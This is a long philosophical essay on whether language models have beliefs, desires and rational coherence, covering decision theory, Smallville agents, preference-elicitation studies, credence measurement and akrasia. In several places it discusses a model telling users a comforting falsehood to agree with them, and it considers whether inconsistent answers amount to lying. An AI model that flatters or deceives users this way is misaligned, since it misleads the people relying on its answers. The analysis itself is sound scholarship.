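The statistician Leonard Savage generalised the method in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from a person's preferences among acts, where an act *a* leads to some outcome *a*(*s*) in each possible state of the world *s*. If her preferences obey his axioms, there are credences *P* and utilities *u* such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

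EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*a*(*s*))

In Savage's theory, a person's preferences fix her credences completely, and they fix her utilities apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. To learn whether she thinks rain more likely than snow tomorrow, for example, we can offer her a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it snows. This works only if she wants the £10. Suppose that every outcome had the same utility *k*. Since her credences add up to 1, every act would then have an expected utility of *k*. A bet on rain would be worth as much to her as a bet on snow, whether she was certain of rain or certain of snow. Savage excluded this case with an axiom that requires a person to prefer at least one outcome to another.

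The example shows only that we cannot infer any credences from the choices of someone who wants nothing. It does not show that she has no credences unless we also assume that there is nothing more to belief than its role in explaining what people do. Stalnaker and the interpretationists accept something close to this assumption, but a representationalist need not.

Davidson held that an interpreter has to attribute a speaker's attitudes together, not one at a time. In *Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action* (1980), he proposed that the interpreter start with the speaker's preferences about which of two sentences is true, then use a decision theory like Ramsey's to work out her credences, her desires and the meanings of her words from the pattern of those preferences.

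The knuckle case has the same difficulty. Suppose that the model gives value *t* to telling the user the truth and *a* to agreeing with her, and that its credence that cracking causes arthritis is *p*. Saying that it does is worth *pt* + *a*, while saying that it doesn't is worth (1 − *p*)*t*. So the model will agree with the user when

*p* > ½(1 − *a*/*t*).

If *a* is zero, the false answer means the model thinks the claim is more likely true than not. If *a* is nine-tenths of *t*, any credence above 0.05 is enough for the model to give that answer. If the model values neither truth nor agreement, it has no reason to prefer either answer, so we can learn nothing about *p* from its answer.

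### Belief as information

If carrying information were enough to make a state a belief, belief would not require desire, since smoke carries information and has no desires. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Dretske held that a mental state represents that *p* if it carried the information that *p* at the end of its owner's learning period. He tied representation to the learning period to allow for error. For example, a child might learn to recognise robins by seeing only robins, then years later mistake a chaffinch for one. Her mental state then falsely represents the chaffinch as a robin. We can describe this error without mentioning her desires.

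But a state can carry information without being a belief. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree has no beliefs about its age. In Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988), an inner indicator becomes a belief when learning gives it control over what the animal does, because of what it indicates. This learning depends on wants. A rat might learn to press a bar when a light comes on, but only if it gets something it wants for doing so. Dretske's work therefore supports representation without desire much more clearly than belief without desire.

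### Belief and make-believe

David Velleman's argument concerns what *Imagination and the motivation of social and collective action* (2026) calls the motivational view. On this view, belief's one defining feature is that it can motivate action alongside suitable desires. O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, notes that the view is attractive because it promises to explain what makes a state a belief in terms of what it moves people to do.

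Velleman replied that imagining can move people to act in the same way as believing. A child playing at being an elephant wants a drink, so he lowers an arm to a bucket as if it were a trunk. If he really were an elephant, this would get him some water. He therefore meets the motivational definition of believing that he is an elephant, but he doesn't believe it. Shah and Velleman extend the point to assuming and supposing, which also involve treating something as true. Velleman concluded that belief must differ in its aim. When we believe something, we aim to treat it as true only if it really is true.

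One reply is to tighten the definition. O'Brien's version requires that the attitude dispose its owner to act "by itself, and relative to a fixed background of desires". The first condition would exclude the child's imagining if the imagining moves him only with help from something else, such as his awareness that he is playing. *The Motivational Role of Belief* (2009) makes the related proposal that our beliefs determine whether and when we act on what we imagine. The child stops acting like an elephant when he notices that lunch is on the table, but imagining that he is an elephant doesn't stop him from believing that lunch is there.

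Whichever side is right, the dispute doesn't undermine the claim that belief depends on desire. Velleman argued that a motivational role isn't enough to make a state a belief, but he didn't argue that a state could be a belief without one. He too explained treating something as true by a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires. His argument matters more for diagnosing particular falsehoods. A model that treats the Earth as flat throughout a long conversation may be doing what the child does, and we can find out by seeing what makes it stop.

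### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson described a race of intelligent creatures called the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the surface of their planet and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but their bodies don't let them act, and Strawson adds that they aren't even disposed to behave in any way. One of them may believe that a storm is coming and hope that it passes to the north.

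The story describes a creature that has beliefs and desires but no behaviour. It is sometimes taken as a case of belief without desire, but the creature hopes for the storm to pass, so it has desires. Roughley says in *Wanting and Affect* that the story is mainly aimed at the idea that wanting something is a disposition to act, and he thinks the objection succeeds. If he is right, the story undermines both halves of Stalnaker's definition, but it gives no reason to think that belief or desire can exist without the other.

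A defender of the definition could say that the Weather Watchers have the dispositions, since they would move towards shelter if they had legs. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, objects to replies of this kind. If "would act if able" counts, we can always say that someone with a desire has a disposition, and the claim no longer tells us anything about desire. Schwitzgebel instead compares the Weather Watchers to people with paralysis, who have an excuse for not acting. Since he counts experiences as part of belief, enough of the usual pattern remains for belief.

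Strawson's account of desire wouldn't support attributing desires to a language model. He linked wanting closely to pleasure and displeasure, although Roughley finds little argument for the link. He also held that only a being capable of experience has any mental properties. One of his examples is a box that sorts discs from squares as they pass over its round and square holes. We can sort the same shapes, but Strawson held that if this ability is mental at all, it is mental only in us. He said he was expounding an intuition, not arguing for it. Intuitions about Weather Watchers, which have experience but no behaviour, are a poor guide to language models, which have a great deal of behaviour and may have no experience.

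To find belief without desire, we have to change the story and imagine a Weather Watcher that doesn't care about the weather or anything else, but still sees the clouds and expects rain. This seems possible. A woman so apathetic that she wants nothing for an hour doesn't seem to lose her belief that Paris is the capital of France, as she would if belief required actual desires. Stalnaker could answer that she would act on the belief as soon as she wanted something, such as to win a quiz. But that makes the requirement much weaker, because the belief would only have to be able to guide her actions given whatever desires she might come to have, whether or not she has any now.

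### What would a model's desire be?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe their paper *What Does ChatGPT Want?* as an interpretationist guide. People who ask this question often mean different things by it, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

Some people who attribute desires to a language model mean its training objective. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, but that doesn't show that the finished model wants to predict text, because a system need not pursue the goal that shaped it. Evolution favoured people who had children, for example, yet plenty of people want none. When someone uses a trained model, usually nothing scores its predictions, and it may do things that don't fit the aim of predicting text.

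Others use "desire" to mean the goal in the model's instructions. If a user asks the model to win at chess, it chooses moves that help it win, and a spectator could predict many of them by assuming it wants to win. If the next user asks it to lose gracefully to a child, it will try to do that instead.

A stable preference would show up across many situations, including ones where nobody had asked for it, and would lead the model to pursue the same end by different means. If a model avoided upsetting its users whether it was marking an essay, playing chess or discussing knuckles, and found different ways of doing so in each case, that would be better evidence of a desire than any single obliging answer. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that people converse for reasons. We ask questions because we want to know something and think the other person may be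 able to tell us. A stable preference would give the model a reason for what it says in a conversation.

Some philosophers hold a hedonic theory of desire, which requires more still. On this theory, someone wants *P* only if she is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to her that *P*. A system with no conscious experience therefore couldn't want anything, however persistently it pursued a goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject the theory in *AI Wellbeing*. They think we can conceive of someone who does her duty because she wants to do what is right, but takes no pleasure in it.

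### Games and agents

Goldstein and Levinstein think a system without dispositions to act has neither beliefs nor desires, so they look for such dispositions. They first deal with the worry that a model can't act because it only produces text. Some models control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, directed a robotic arm to fetch a bag of crisps. In any case, we wouldn't deny beliefs and desires to a person who interacted with the world only through typed messages.

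Goldstein and Levinstein's early evidence comes from experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) with games that economists use to study cooperation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT offered more generous splits if it had previously played the responder. GPT-4's offers stayed the same, but as a responder it would settle for less if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory in dealing with other agents. Playing the other role may have helped the models understand it better, but the earlier text may instead have pushed their later answers in one direction, as an irrelevant remark can do.

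Coding agents, which are models that can edit files, run programs and search the web, provide stronger evidence. Given a large task, such an agent divides it into steps, writes the code, runs tests and tries something else when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent has a belief about what the code currently does and a desire to make it do what the user asked. A list of fixed responses would have to be very long to predict the same behavior.

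Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The user supplies the agent's goal, each session usually starts without any memory of the last, and post-training may have produced only a collection of habits that depend on the prompt. The first is not much of an objection by itself, since an employee can sincerely try to finish a task that her manager chose. Forgetting doesn't rule out desire either, because people with severe amnesia want things. The third is more serious, because if the agent's conduct comes from a mix of tendencies produced by pretraining, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, there may be no single set of desires that explains it.

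They think instability may be the most serious objection to attributing beliefs and desires to models at all, and suggest two responses. The first is that each session involves a new agent with its own desires, much as Chalmers finds a separate quasi-agent in each conversation. The chess player, for example, has no interest in poetry but does want to win. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, so inconsistent answers are evidence that the model is lying, not that it lacks beliefs. If so, the model in the knuckle case knows that its second answer is false.

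These responses predict different things. If the model wants to please its users, its answers should change when their wishes change, but not when only the punctuation changes. The answers should also move toward what the user would like to hear, so a user who distrusts her doctor should be told that cracking is harmless. But the hypothesis needs limits, because it predicts nothing if every answer counts as an attempt to please someone.

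Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They find the evidence from games suggestive and the performance of agents hard to dismiss, but they want to know how well a model's plans hold up when the prompt changes. They expect representationalists to reach a verdict more easily than interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals, while the behavioural evidence is still limited.

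### A party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend a more confident conclusion about what they call language agents, which combine a language model with written records of the agent's observations and goals. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. As the inhabitant moves around, the program adds its observations to a file called the memory stream. The program then uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to identify important memories, draw general conclusions from them and plan the inhabitant's day.

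One inhabitant's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The inhabitant went round the town inviting everyone and asking what they would like to do there, then used their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little would connect these conversations or explain why a party gradually took shape.

They propose that an inhabitant believes *P* when its memory stream contains a sentence stating *P*, and desires *P* when the file contains a sentence stating that it desires *P*. Writing down "You desire a party" doesn't create a desire by itself. The sentence counts as a desire because the program treats the party as something to bring about, whereas it treats belief sentences as records of how things are. Goals also affect which new observations an inhabitant attends to, and some philosophers count influence on attention as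 part of what desire does.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable interpretationist theory, and every viable dispositionalist theory that doesn't require conscious experience, implies that language agents have beliefs and desires. This is compatible with Goldstein and Levinstein's caution, because the memory stream and stated goals give a Smallville inhabitant a continuity that a model on its own lacks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also accept that, on theories like Stalnaker's, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs if it responded to its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Some readers will see that as a reason to doubt the theories.

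A case like the knuckle-cracking one would be easier to judge with a language agent. If the agent's memory stream recorded that cracking knuckles is harmless, but the agent told a neighbour the opposite, we could look for the reason among its recorded goals. The record could still be incomplete, because the language model that writes the agent's sentences might represent something that never reaches the memory stream.

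### Measuring preferences directly

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer and check whether the answers are consistent, as Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They showed each model pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, made it choose one outcome from each pair, and looked for the utilities that best predicted its choices. The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities fitted its answers. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) was below 1 percent.

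They also asked about gambles, and found that larger models tended to value a gamble at close to the expected utility of its outcomes. They gave no probabilities for some of the gambles, so the models had to rely on their own estimates. This comes close to Savage's method, because it tests credences and utilities together. Some of the utilities were disturbing. Those for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

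It is doubtful that GPT-4o wanted any such thing. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested models' stated values in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) and found that the answers changed a good deal with the format of the question. In a forced choice, a model that regards two lives as equally valuable still has to pick one, and if it breaks such ties in a regular way, the fitted utilities will show the habit as a preference. The choices were also hypothetical, and a model could give consistent replies about imaginary rescues without being disposed to rescue anyone.

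Tests that let a model choose what to do avoid part of this problem. Daily Nous (2025) quotes a welfare assessment of Claude 4 that Anthropic, its developer, published with the model. An outside organisation, Eleos AI, carried out part of the assessment, which reports "consistent behavioral preferences" across several kinds of experiment. Claude avoided tasks that could contribute to real harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical conversations. This is not surprising, because Anthropic had tried to give Claude a character of this sort. The preferences could still be real, since people get many of theirs from their upbringing. The evidence supports a few broad preferences better than it supports any precise scale of values, and it doesn't show whether Claude has the desire to agree that would explain a sycophantic falsehood.

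### What remains if models want nothing

If further tests found no stable preferences in language models, interpretationists would have to stop attributing beliefs to them too, because they attribute beliefs and desires together. Anyone who reads Stalnaker's definition strictly would have to do the same. If a system has no desires, no behaviour counts as getting it what it wants, so the definition can't distinguish believing that cracking is harmless from believing that it isn't.

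The weaker reading, which allowed the apathetic woman to keep her beliefs, would let models keep theirs too. A user can give a model different goals and see what information it uses for each. She might ask it to reassure a worried patient, then to win a medical quiz, then to suggest a popular myth for a character in a novel to repeat. The model might tell the patient that cracking knuckles is harmless, give the same answer in the quiz, and offer the novelist the claim that it causes arthritis. If so, it has used the same information for three different goals. Each answer alone would show little, but together they are hard to explain unless the model takes the claim about arthritis to be false.

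A system without desires could also have Schwitzgebel's belief*, because his conditions concern only what a model says and infers. Representationalists are divided. Herrmann and Levinstein require a state to guide what the model writes, which it could do in a system with no lasting desires. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that even on views like Fodor's, beliefs generally can't be separated entirely from desires. A researcher who finds a state that represents the user as satisfied still has to decide whether the model believes the user is satisfied or is trying to satisfy the user. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes one method, which is to check whether the state plays the role of exactly one of a belief, a desire or an intention. If nothing in the model ever played the role of a desire, it would be harder to say what made the other states beliefs.

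A model with beliefs but no desires could have false or contradictory beliefs. It could hardly lie, because lying requires intending to say what one believes is false, and it is hard to see how a system that wanted nothing could have that intention. It also couldn't engage in wishful thinking, which requires wanting something to be true.

Desire also bears on whether a system can be harmed. On desire-satisfaction theories of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied, so anything with desires of the right kind could be worse off when they are frustrated. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents may have wellbeing on these grounds even if they have no conscious experience, but Goldstein and Levinstein allow that consciousness may also be required. On hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter, so a frustrated desire would harm a system only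 if it caused displeasure. On either theory, having beliefs doesn't seem to be enough for a system to be harmed, even when those beliefs are false.

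## How much incoherence can a believer show?

In the knuckle case, a model denies in one conversation what it asserts in another. People do this too, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. But if a woman contradicted herself every few minutes, on every subject, and never noticed, we would soon be unable to say what she believed. Philosophers disagree about whether such incoherence only makes beliefs hard to identify or, past some point, means there are none.

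### Rationality as a condition of belief

In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels assume that anyone who has beliefs ought to hold them rationally. They dispute the Rationality Constraint, the further claim that nothing can have beliefs unless it actually meets some minimal standard of rationality. They count Davidson, Dennett and Lewis among its supporters.

In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) argues from the premise that beliefs differ from one another partly in their logical relations to other beliefs. Suppose a woman says that cracking her knuckles causes arthritis, but sees no conflict between this and the claim that nobody has ever got arthritis that way. The less her other statements fit with what she said, the less reason we have to think that it expresses a belief about causes. Davidson treats this as a matter of degree. We can easily understand small lapses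 in someone who is otherwise sensible, but large ones gradually undermine any description of her in terms of beliefs.

He also holds that no belief is irrational on its own. He once walked into his neighbours' house by mistake. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought she was being kind, and when he noticed unfamiliar furniture, he thought his wife had been rearranging things. He was irrational because he broke a rule he himself accepted, that someone who keeps having to invent strange explanations should consider another hypothesis, and not because his belief that he was at home was false. So a false belief about knuckles, however silly, is irrational only if it conflicts with something else the believer accepts.

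Nobody could meet a standard of perfect consistency. Checking whether beliefs about 100 independent matters are consistent would take a truth table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak required only that a believer draw some of the sound inferences from her beliefs and remove some of the contradictions among them.

People often fail simple tests of reasoning. In one, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants see four cards showing A, B, 1 and 2. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants say which cards they would turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has a 1 on its back. The right answer is A and 2, because an A behind the 2 would break the rule. According to Sullivan-Bissett's *Irrationality* (2025), more than 90 percent of people get this kind of problem wrong. In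 another test, 85 percent of participants judged that Linda, a former student activist, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The philosopher Stephen Stich used such results in 1985 to argue that believers need not be rational. Smithies and colleagues reply that the experiments show only that believers need not be perfectly rational. Even psychologists with a bleak view of human reasoning accept that people's mental shortcuts often give sensible answers. People also do better with familiar material. In one group of students, 75 percent chose correctly when the rule on the cards concerned the legal drinking age.

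Delusions are a harder case. A man may insist that an imposter has replaced his daughter, although the supposed imposter knows things that only his daughter could know. *Precis of Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2012), Lisa Bortolotti's summary of her book on whether belief requires rationality, argues that delusions are beliefs. Bortolotti points out that ordinary beliefs fail the same tests of rationality, since people are superstitious, misjudge probabilities and reverse their preferences for no good reason. Others doubt that delusions are beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions features that delusions share with imagining, desire and acceptance.

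Even if the man does believe that his daughter is an imposter, he presumably knows what a daughter is, where he lives and how to use a telephone. Davidson could therefore accept him as a believer with one wildly irrational belief. The case refutes the view that every belief must be rational, but a believer may still have to be rational on the whole.

Smithies and colleagues reject that weaker view too. They argue that human irrationality lies on a continuum with more extreme forms that we can conceive of, including that of whole communities whose beliefs meet no minimal standard. They think we understand belief partly from our own case, because we experience our beliefs as feelings of conviction. This doesn't make it much easier to attribute beliefs to an incoherent model, because felt conviction then matters instead of coherence, and a model's reports of its own feelings are weak evidence.

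### Irrational or non-rational

A thermometer that reads 15 degrees in a hot room is faulty but not irrational, because rational standards don't apply to it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call a toaster "arational" for the same reason. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because those standards apply to her and she doesn't meet them.

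Some of what people do is also non-rational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. Sullivan-Bissett's example is idly imagining that she is the world Rubik's Cube champion. Inferences are less likely to be non-rational. If she believes *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, she is rational to conclude *q* and irrational to conclude not-*q*. A critic can therefore call a model's contradictory answers irrational only if those answers express beliefs.

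Contradictions are easier to identify than most other kinds of irrationality. To judge whether a belief is reasonable given the evidence, we have to know what the evidence is. But someone who believes both *p* and not-*p* is irrational whatever *p* is. Researchers can therefore test a model's coherence even on subjects where they don't know the truth.

### Which models ought to be coherent?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not others. In their view, the norms apply to people because our beliefs are meant to represent the world, which contains no contradictions, so a contradictory set of beliefs must include a falsehood. A network that has only been through pretraining has the task of matching the text it learns from, which is full of contradictions, so requiring it to be coherent would make it worse at that task.

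Post-training can change this. If it rewards true answers, it favours internal states that help the model say true things, and being true becomes part of those states' function. Two contradictory states can't both be true, so at least one fails to fulfil its function. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model is subject to norms of coherence if its developers have trained it to be truthful. They think developers might also make a model subject to these norms by selecting true pretraining text, or by connecting the model to the world through a camera.

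This argument works only if a model's internal states represent the world and help to cause what it writes, and if post-training rewards truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they believe is true. Raters may also prefer agreeable answers. If they reward agreement more than accuracy, a model that tells one user that cracking knuckles is harmless and another that it causes arthritis may be doing what it was trained to do.

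It is therefore hard to tell whether a real model that contradicts itself has failed to meet the norm that post-training introduced or has successfully learned contradictory text. To separate these explanations, the same group trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in the text. Hofweber and colleagues take this largely as evidence that rational norms affect models, but a model that merely copied its training text would show the same pattern. The methods the group tried for updating the model's beliefs fell far short of an ideal reasoner's response to new evidence.

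### What incoherent credences cost

Credences can be incoherent too. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that cracking her knuckles causes arthritis and a credence of 0.6 that it doesn't. If she values bets by her credences, she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if cracking causes arthritis, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so she spends $1.20, gets back $1.00, and loses 20 cents whether or not cracking causes arthritis. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If her credences were 0.6 and 0.4, she would pay $1.00 for the pair and break even.

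Hofweber and colleagues base their argument on accuracy, which applies to a model's credences even if the model has no use for money. They use the Brier score, which adds up the squared distance of each credence from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so a lower score is better. One of the woman's credences is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so her score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not cracking causes arthritis. If both credences were 0.5, her score would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. She can therefore tell, without knowing anything about arthritis, that those credences would be more accurate. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey those laws and are more accurate however things turn out.

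To apply this to a model, Hofweber and colleagues have to say what its credences are. They define its credence in *p* by how it would answer the question "Is it the case that *p*?":

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Here as(*p*) is the total probability of answers that agree, such as "yes" and "sure", and ds(*p*) is the total probability of answers that disagree. If as(*p*) is 0.54, ds(*p*) is 0.36 and irrelevant answers account for the other 0.10, the model's credence is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6.

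The definition allows a model to be incoherent, because its credences in *p* and not-*p* don't have to add up to 1. But the definition measures only what the model is inclined to say, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it won't work for a model that can lie. In the knuckle case, the answer about arthritis would count as the model's opinion even if the model believed the opposite.

### Do current methods measure credences?

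Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who say a model is 75 percent confident generally mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have credences, the usual methods may not detect them, in which case statements about how confident models are could be generally false.

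The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. Because the model picks tokens partly at random, it might say 75 percent once and 90 percent the next time, so a single report is unreliable. Researchers can instead ask a question many times and count the answers, but the counts depend on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours the most probable tokens. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, but lowering it to 0.5 changes the ratio from 4:1 to 16:1, so the model says "yes" about 94 percent of the time. Raising it to 2 changes the ratio to 2:1, so the model says "yes" about 67 percent of the time.

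Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this distortion by sampling from all the tokens at the temperature used in training. But they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies match the model's credences.

Researchers can also calculate credences from the output probabilities, as Hofweber and colleagues do. Keeling and Street object that a formula like theirs ignores answers such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express a degree of confidence. It is unclear how to combine a 70 percent probability of "yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues exclude such answers so that they can check whether a model that says "I am certain" has the credence to justify it.

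A harder objection to answer is that a model can give "yes" different probabilities for equivalent questions. If someone asks whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, for example, the probability may differ from the one it gives when she asks whether it is true that he did. Either its credence depends on the wording or the method is measuring something else. The same problem arises if the method yields a credence of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation. The model's credences may be incoherent, or the numbers may not be credences.

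### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that the way language models produce text makes their outputs incoherent. Suppose a model assigns coherent probabilities to a parcel's location: 0.4 to Leeds, 0.4 to York and 0.2 to everywhere else. If the model always gives the most probable answer, it says no when asked whether the parcel is in Leeds, because "no" has a probability of 0.6. It says no to York for the same reason. But it says yes when asked whether the parcel is in Leeds or York, because "yes" has a probability of 0.8, and this contradicts its other two answers taken together.

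Some philosophers think it is reasonable for people to guess like this, so Goldstein also considers a model that bets. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model is unsure which of three views about their probabilities is right.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
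| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent, but the model's most probable answers are incoherent when taken together. Its most probable answer for "A or B" is 30 percent, because views 2 and 3 agree on that figure and have a combined weight of 0.6. If each bet pays $100, the model will buy a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. It is then $40 down and can't recover the money, because it must use any winnings from the first two bets to pay out on the third. A sensible person with the same uncertainty would average the three views, and her figures would be coherent.

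Choices can be incoherent in a similar way. A model that is unsure how to rank three options may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, much as a committee's votes can form a cycle even though each member ranks the options consistently. Someone could then charge the model a small fee for each swap to an option it prefers, and repeat the cycle.

Goldstein's argument assumes that the model's probabilities for answers to different questions fit together logically and that the model is uncertain what to say. In the betting example, no single view can have a weight of more than a half. He considers the objection that a model might average the views internally and become certain of the result. He replies that training penalises extreme probabilities and that people's statements about likelihood are as varied as the rest of their writing.

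This reply is unconvincing as a claim about what models can never do. A model can assign a probability near 1 to "56" after "7 × 8 =", although people sometimes write other numbers there. If a model wrote out the three views in its reasoning trace and averaged them, it could assign an equally high probability to "21%". It might not average them, or it might start from different views each time, but token prediction does not rule out this result.

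Goldstein also accepts that the argument applies to questions in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers of 30 percent for A and 40 percent for B are in its context, so it can answer 70 percent for "A or B". If each conversation involves a different agent, as Chalmers's account of quasi-agents suggests, each agent may be coherent. A bookmaker can also make a sure profit from two coherent people who disagree about the odds.

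Goldstein thinks these results may threaten the idea that models have beliefs at all. When people choose inconsistently, we can still explain most of what they do by their beliefs and desires, and attribute the lapses to noise or particular biases. He argues that a model's outputs are better explained by its following its token probabilities. But that explanation predicts an answer only if we know the probabilities, and a list of them for every possible prompt would be impossibly long. By Lederman and Mahowald's standard, a belief that cracking is harmless could still explain a model's answers well if it predicted most of them much more simply than such a list.

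A representationalist might look for coherent credences inside the model instead. Goldstein replies that beliefs and desires together cause actions, while a model selects its outputs by their probability, not their value. He admits that a thinker trapped inside a model, controlling only its token probabilities, could have coherent beliefs and still lose the bets.

At most, then, the argument shows that models, like people, fall short of ideal rationality, but not how far short they fall. Goldstein says this needs measuring, and suggests that being coherent as often as people are might be enough for models to have beliefs.

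### How coherent are current models?

Mazeika and colleagues ran preference tests that bear directly on Goldstein's argument. They found that preference cycles were rare in the largest models, at least while the question format stayed the same.

The evidence about factual beliefs is mixed. Larger models did better on the consistency checks in *The MASK Benchmark*, but every model that Sokol and colleagues tested eventually changed its answers under pressure. To compare models with people, as Goldstein suggests, researchers would have to ask people the same questions, with the same format changes and under the same pressure.

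Davidson's standard allows a good deal of contradiction if most of what a system says is true and coherent. On well-known subjects such as geography, current models probably meet that part of his standard, although he also required contact with the world. Cherniak's standard is easier to meet, since a model need only draw some sound conclusions and correct some contradictions. Schwitzgebel's standard for belief* is stricter about any one subject, but confusion about chemistry wouldn't count against a model's belief* about Paris.

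Herrmann and Levinstein require the inner state to be coherent. The evidence for this is less favourable, though the problems with negation and with transfer between tasks may come from the probes rather than the models. If Smithies and colleagues are right, no amount of incoherence would show that a model has no beliefs.

Two conflicting answers about knuckles are therefore not enough to show that a model has no beliefs, even on the stricter views. At most, they are evidence that it has no settled belief about knuckles.

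## Akrasia: acting or believing against one's own judgement

Even a model with a settled belief about knuckles might say the opposite, just as people often go against views they hold firmly. A man might order a third drink while believing that he should have stopped at two. This is practical akrasia, or weakness of will. Epistemic akrasia is believing something while thinking that one's evidence does not justify it. Researchers have applied both ideas to AI systems, but a model must do more than give conflicting answers to count as akratic in either sense.

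### Davidson's puzzle and his solution

Davidson set three conditions for akratic action in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, and Berkich (2006), in *On Two Solutions to Akrasia*, explains the puzzle they raise. Someone acts akratically in doing *x* if and only if:

- she does *x* intentionally;
- she believes that she could do something else, *y*, instead;
- she judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *y* than *x*.

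The judgement doesn't have to be a moral one, and it doesn't have to be correct.

The puzzle comes from two principles that Davidson thought were self-evident in some form. If someone judges that *y* is better than *x*, she wants to do *y* more than *x*. And if she wants to do *y* more than *x* and believes she is free to do either, she will do *y* if she does either intentionally. Suppose the man in the bar judges that going home is better than a third drink, and believes he is free to do either. Then he wants to go home more than he wants the drink, so he will go home if he intentionally does either. He therefore can't intentionally order the drink, yet people often do this sort of thing.

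Davidson's solution was to distinguish two kinds of judgement. "All things considered, going home is better" is conditional, because it is about what the man's reasons, taken together, favour. "Going home is better" is unconditional, and the two principles apply only to unconditional judgements. The conditional judgement doesn't entail the unconditional one, just as accepting that a lie is wrong so far as it is a lie doesn't entail that it is wrong to lie to save a life. So the man can judge that his reasons as a whole favour going home and still conclude unconditionally that the drink is better. He doesn't contradict himself, but he is irrational because he breaks what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires us to do whatever we judge best given all the relevant reasons we have.

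Davidson later gave the example of a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge. His judgement, all things considered, is that he should stay on the tram. He goes back anyway and puts the branch where he found it. He acts intentionally and has a reason, since someone might walk into the branch. But he had already weighed that reason against the others and found it too weak. According to Li's *Davidson on Actions* (2014), Davidson held that a strong desire causes the akratic person to draw the wrong conclusion without giving him a good enough reason for it. To explain how one mind can contain such a conflict, Davidson divided the mind into parts.

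David Pears and Michael Bratman reject the solution because they think people can act even against an unconditional judgement. Berkich points out that Davidson has to deny that this "last-ditch" akrasia ever happens, because his two principles rule it out.

An akratic person is also hard to tell apart from someone who has changed her mind. The psychologist George Ainslie found that the appeal of a reward grows sharply as it gets closer, so a man who prefers on Tuesday to stay sober at the weekend may prefer to drink by the time he reaches the bar. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, asks why we shouldn't say that the man's judgement changed along with his preference, then changed back when he felt regret.

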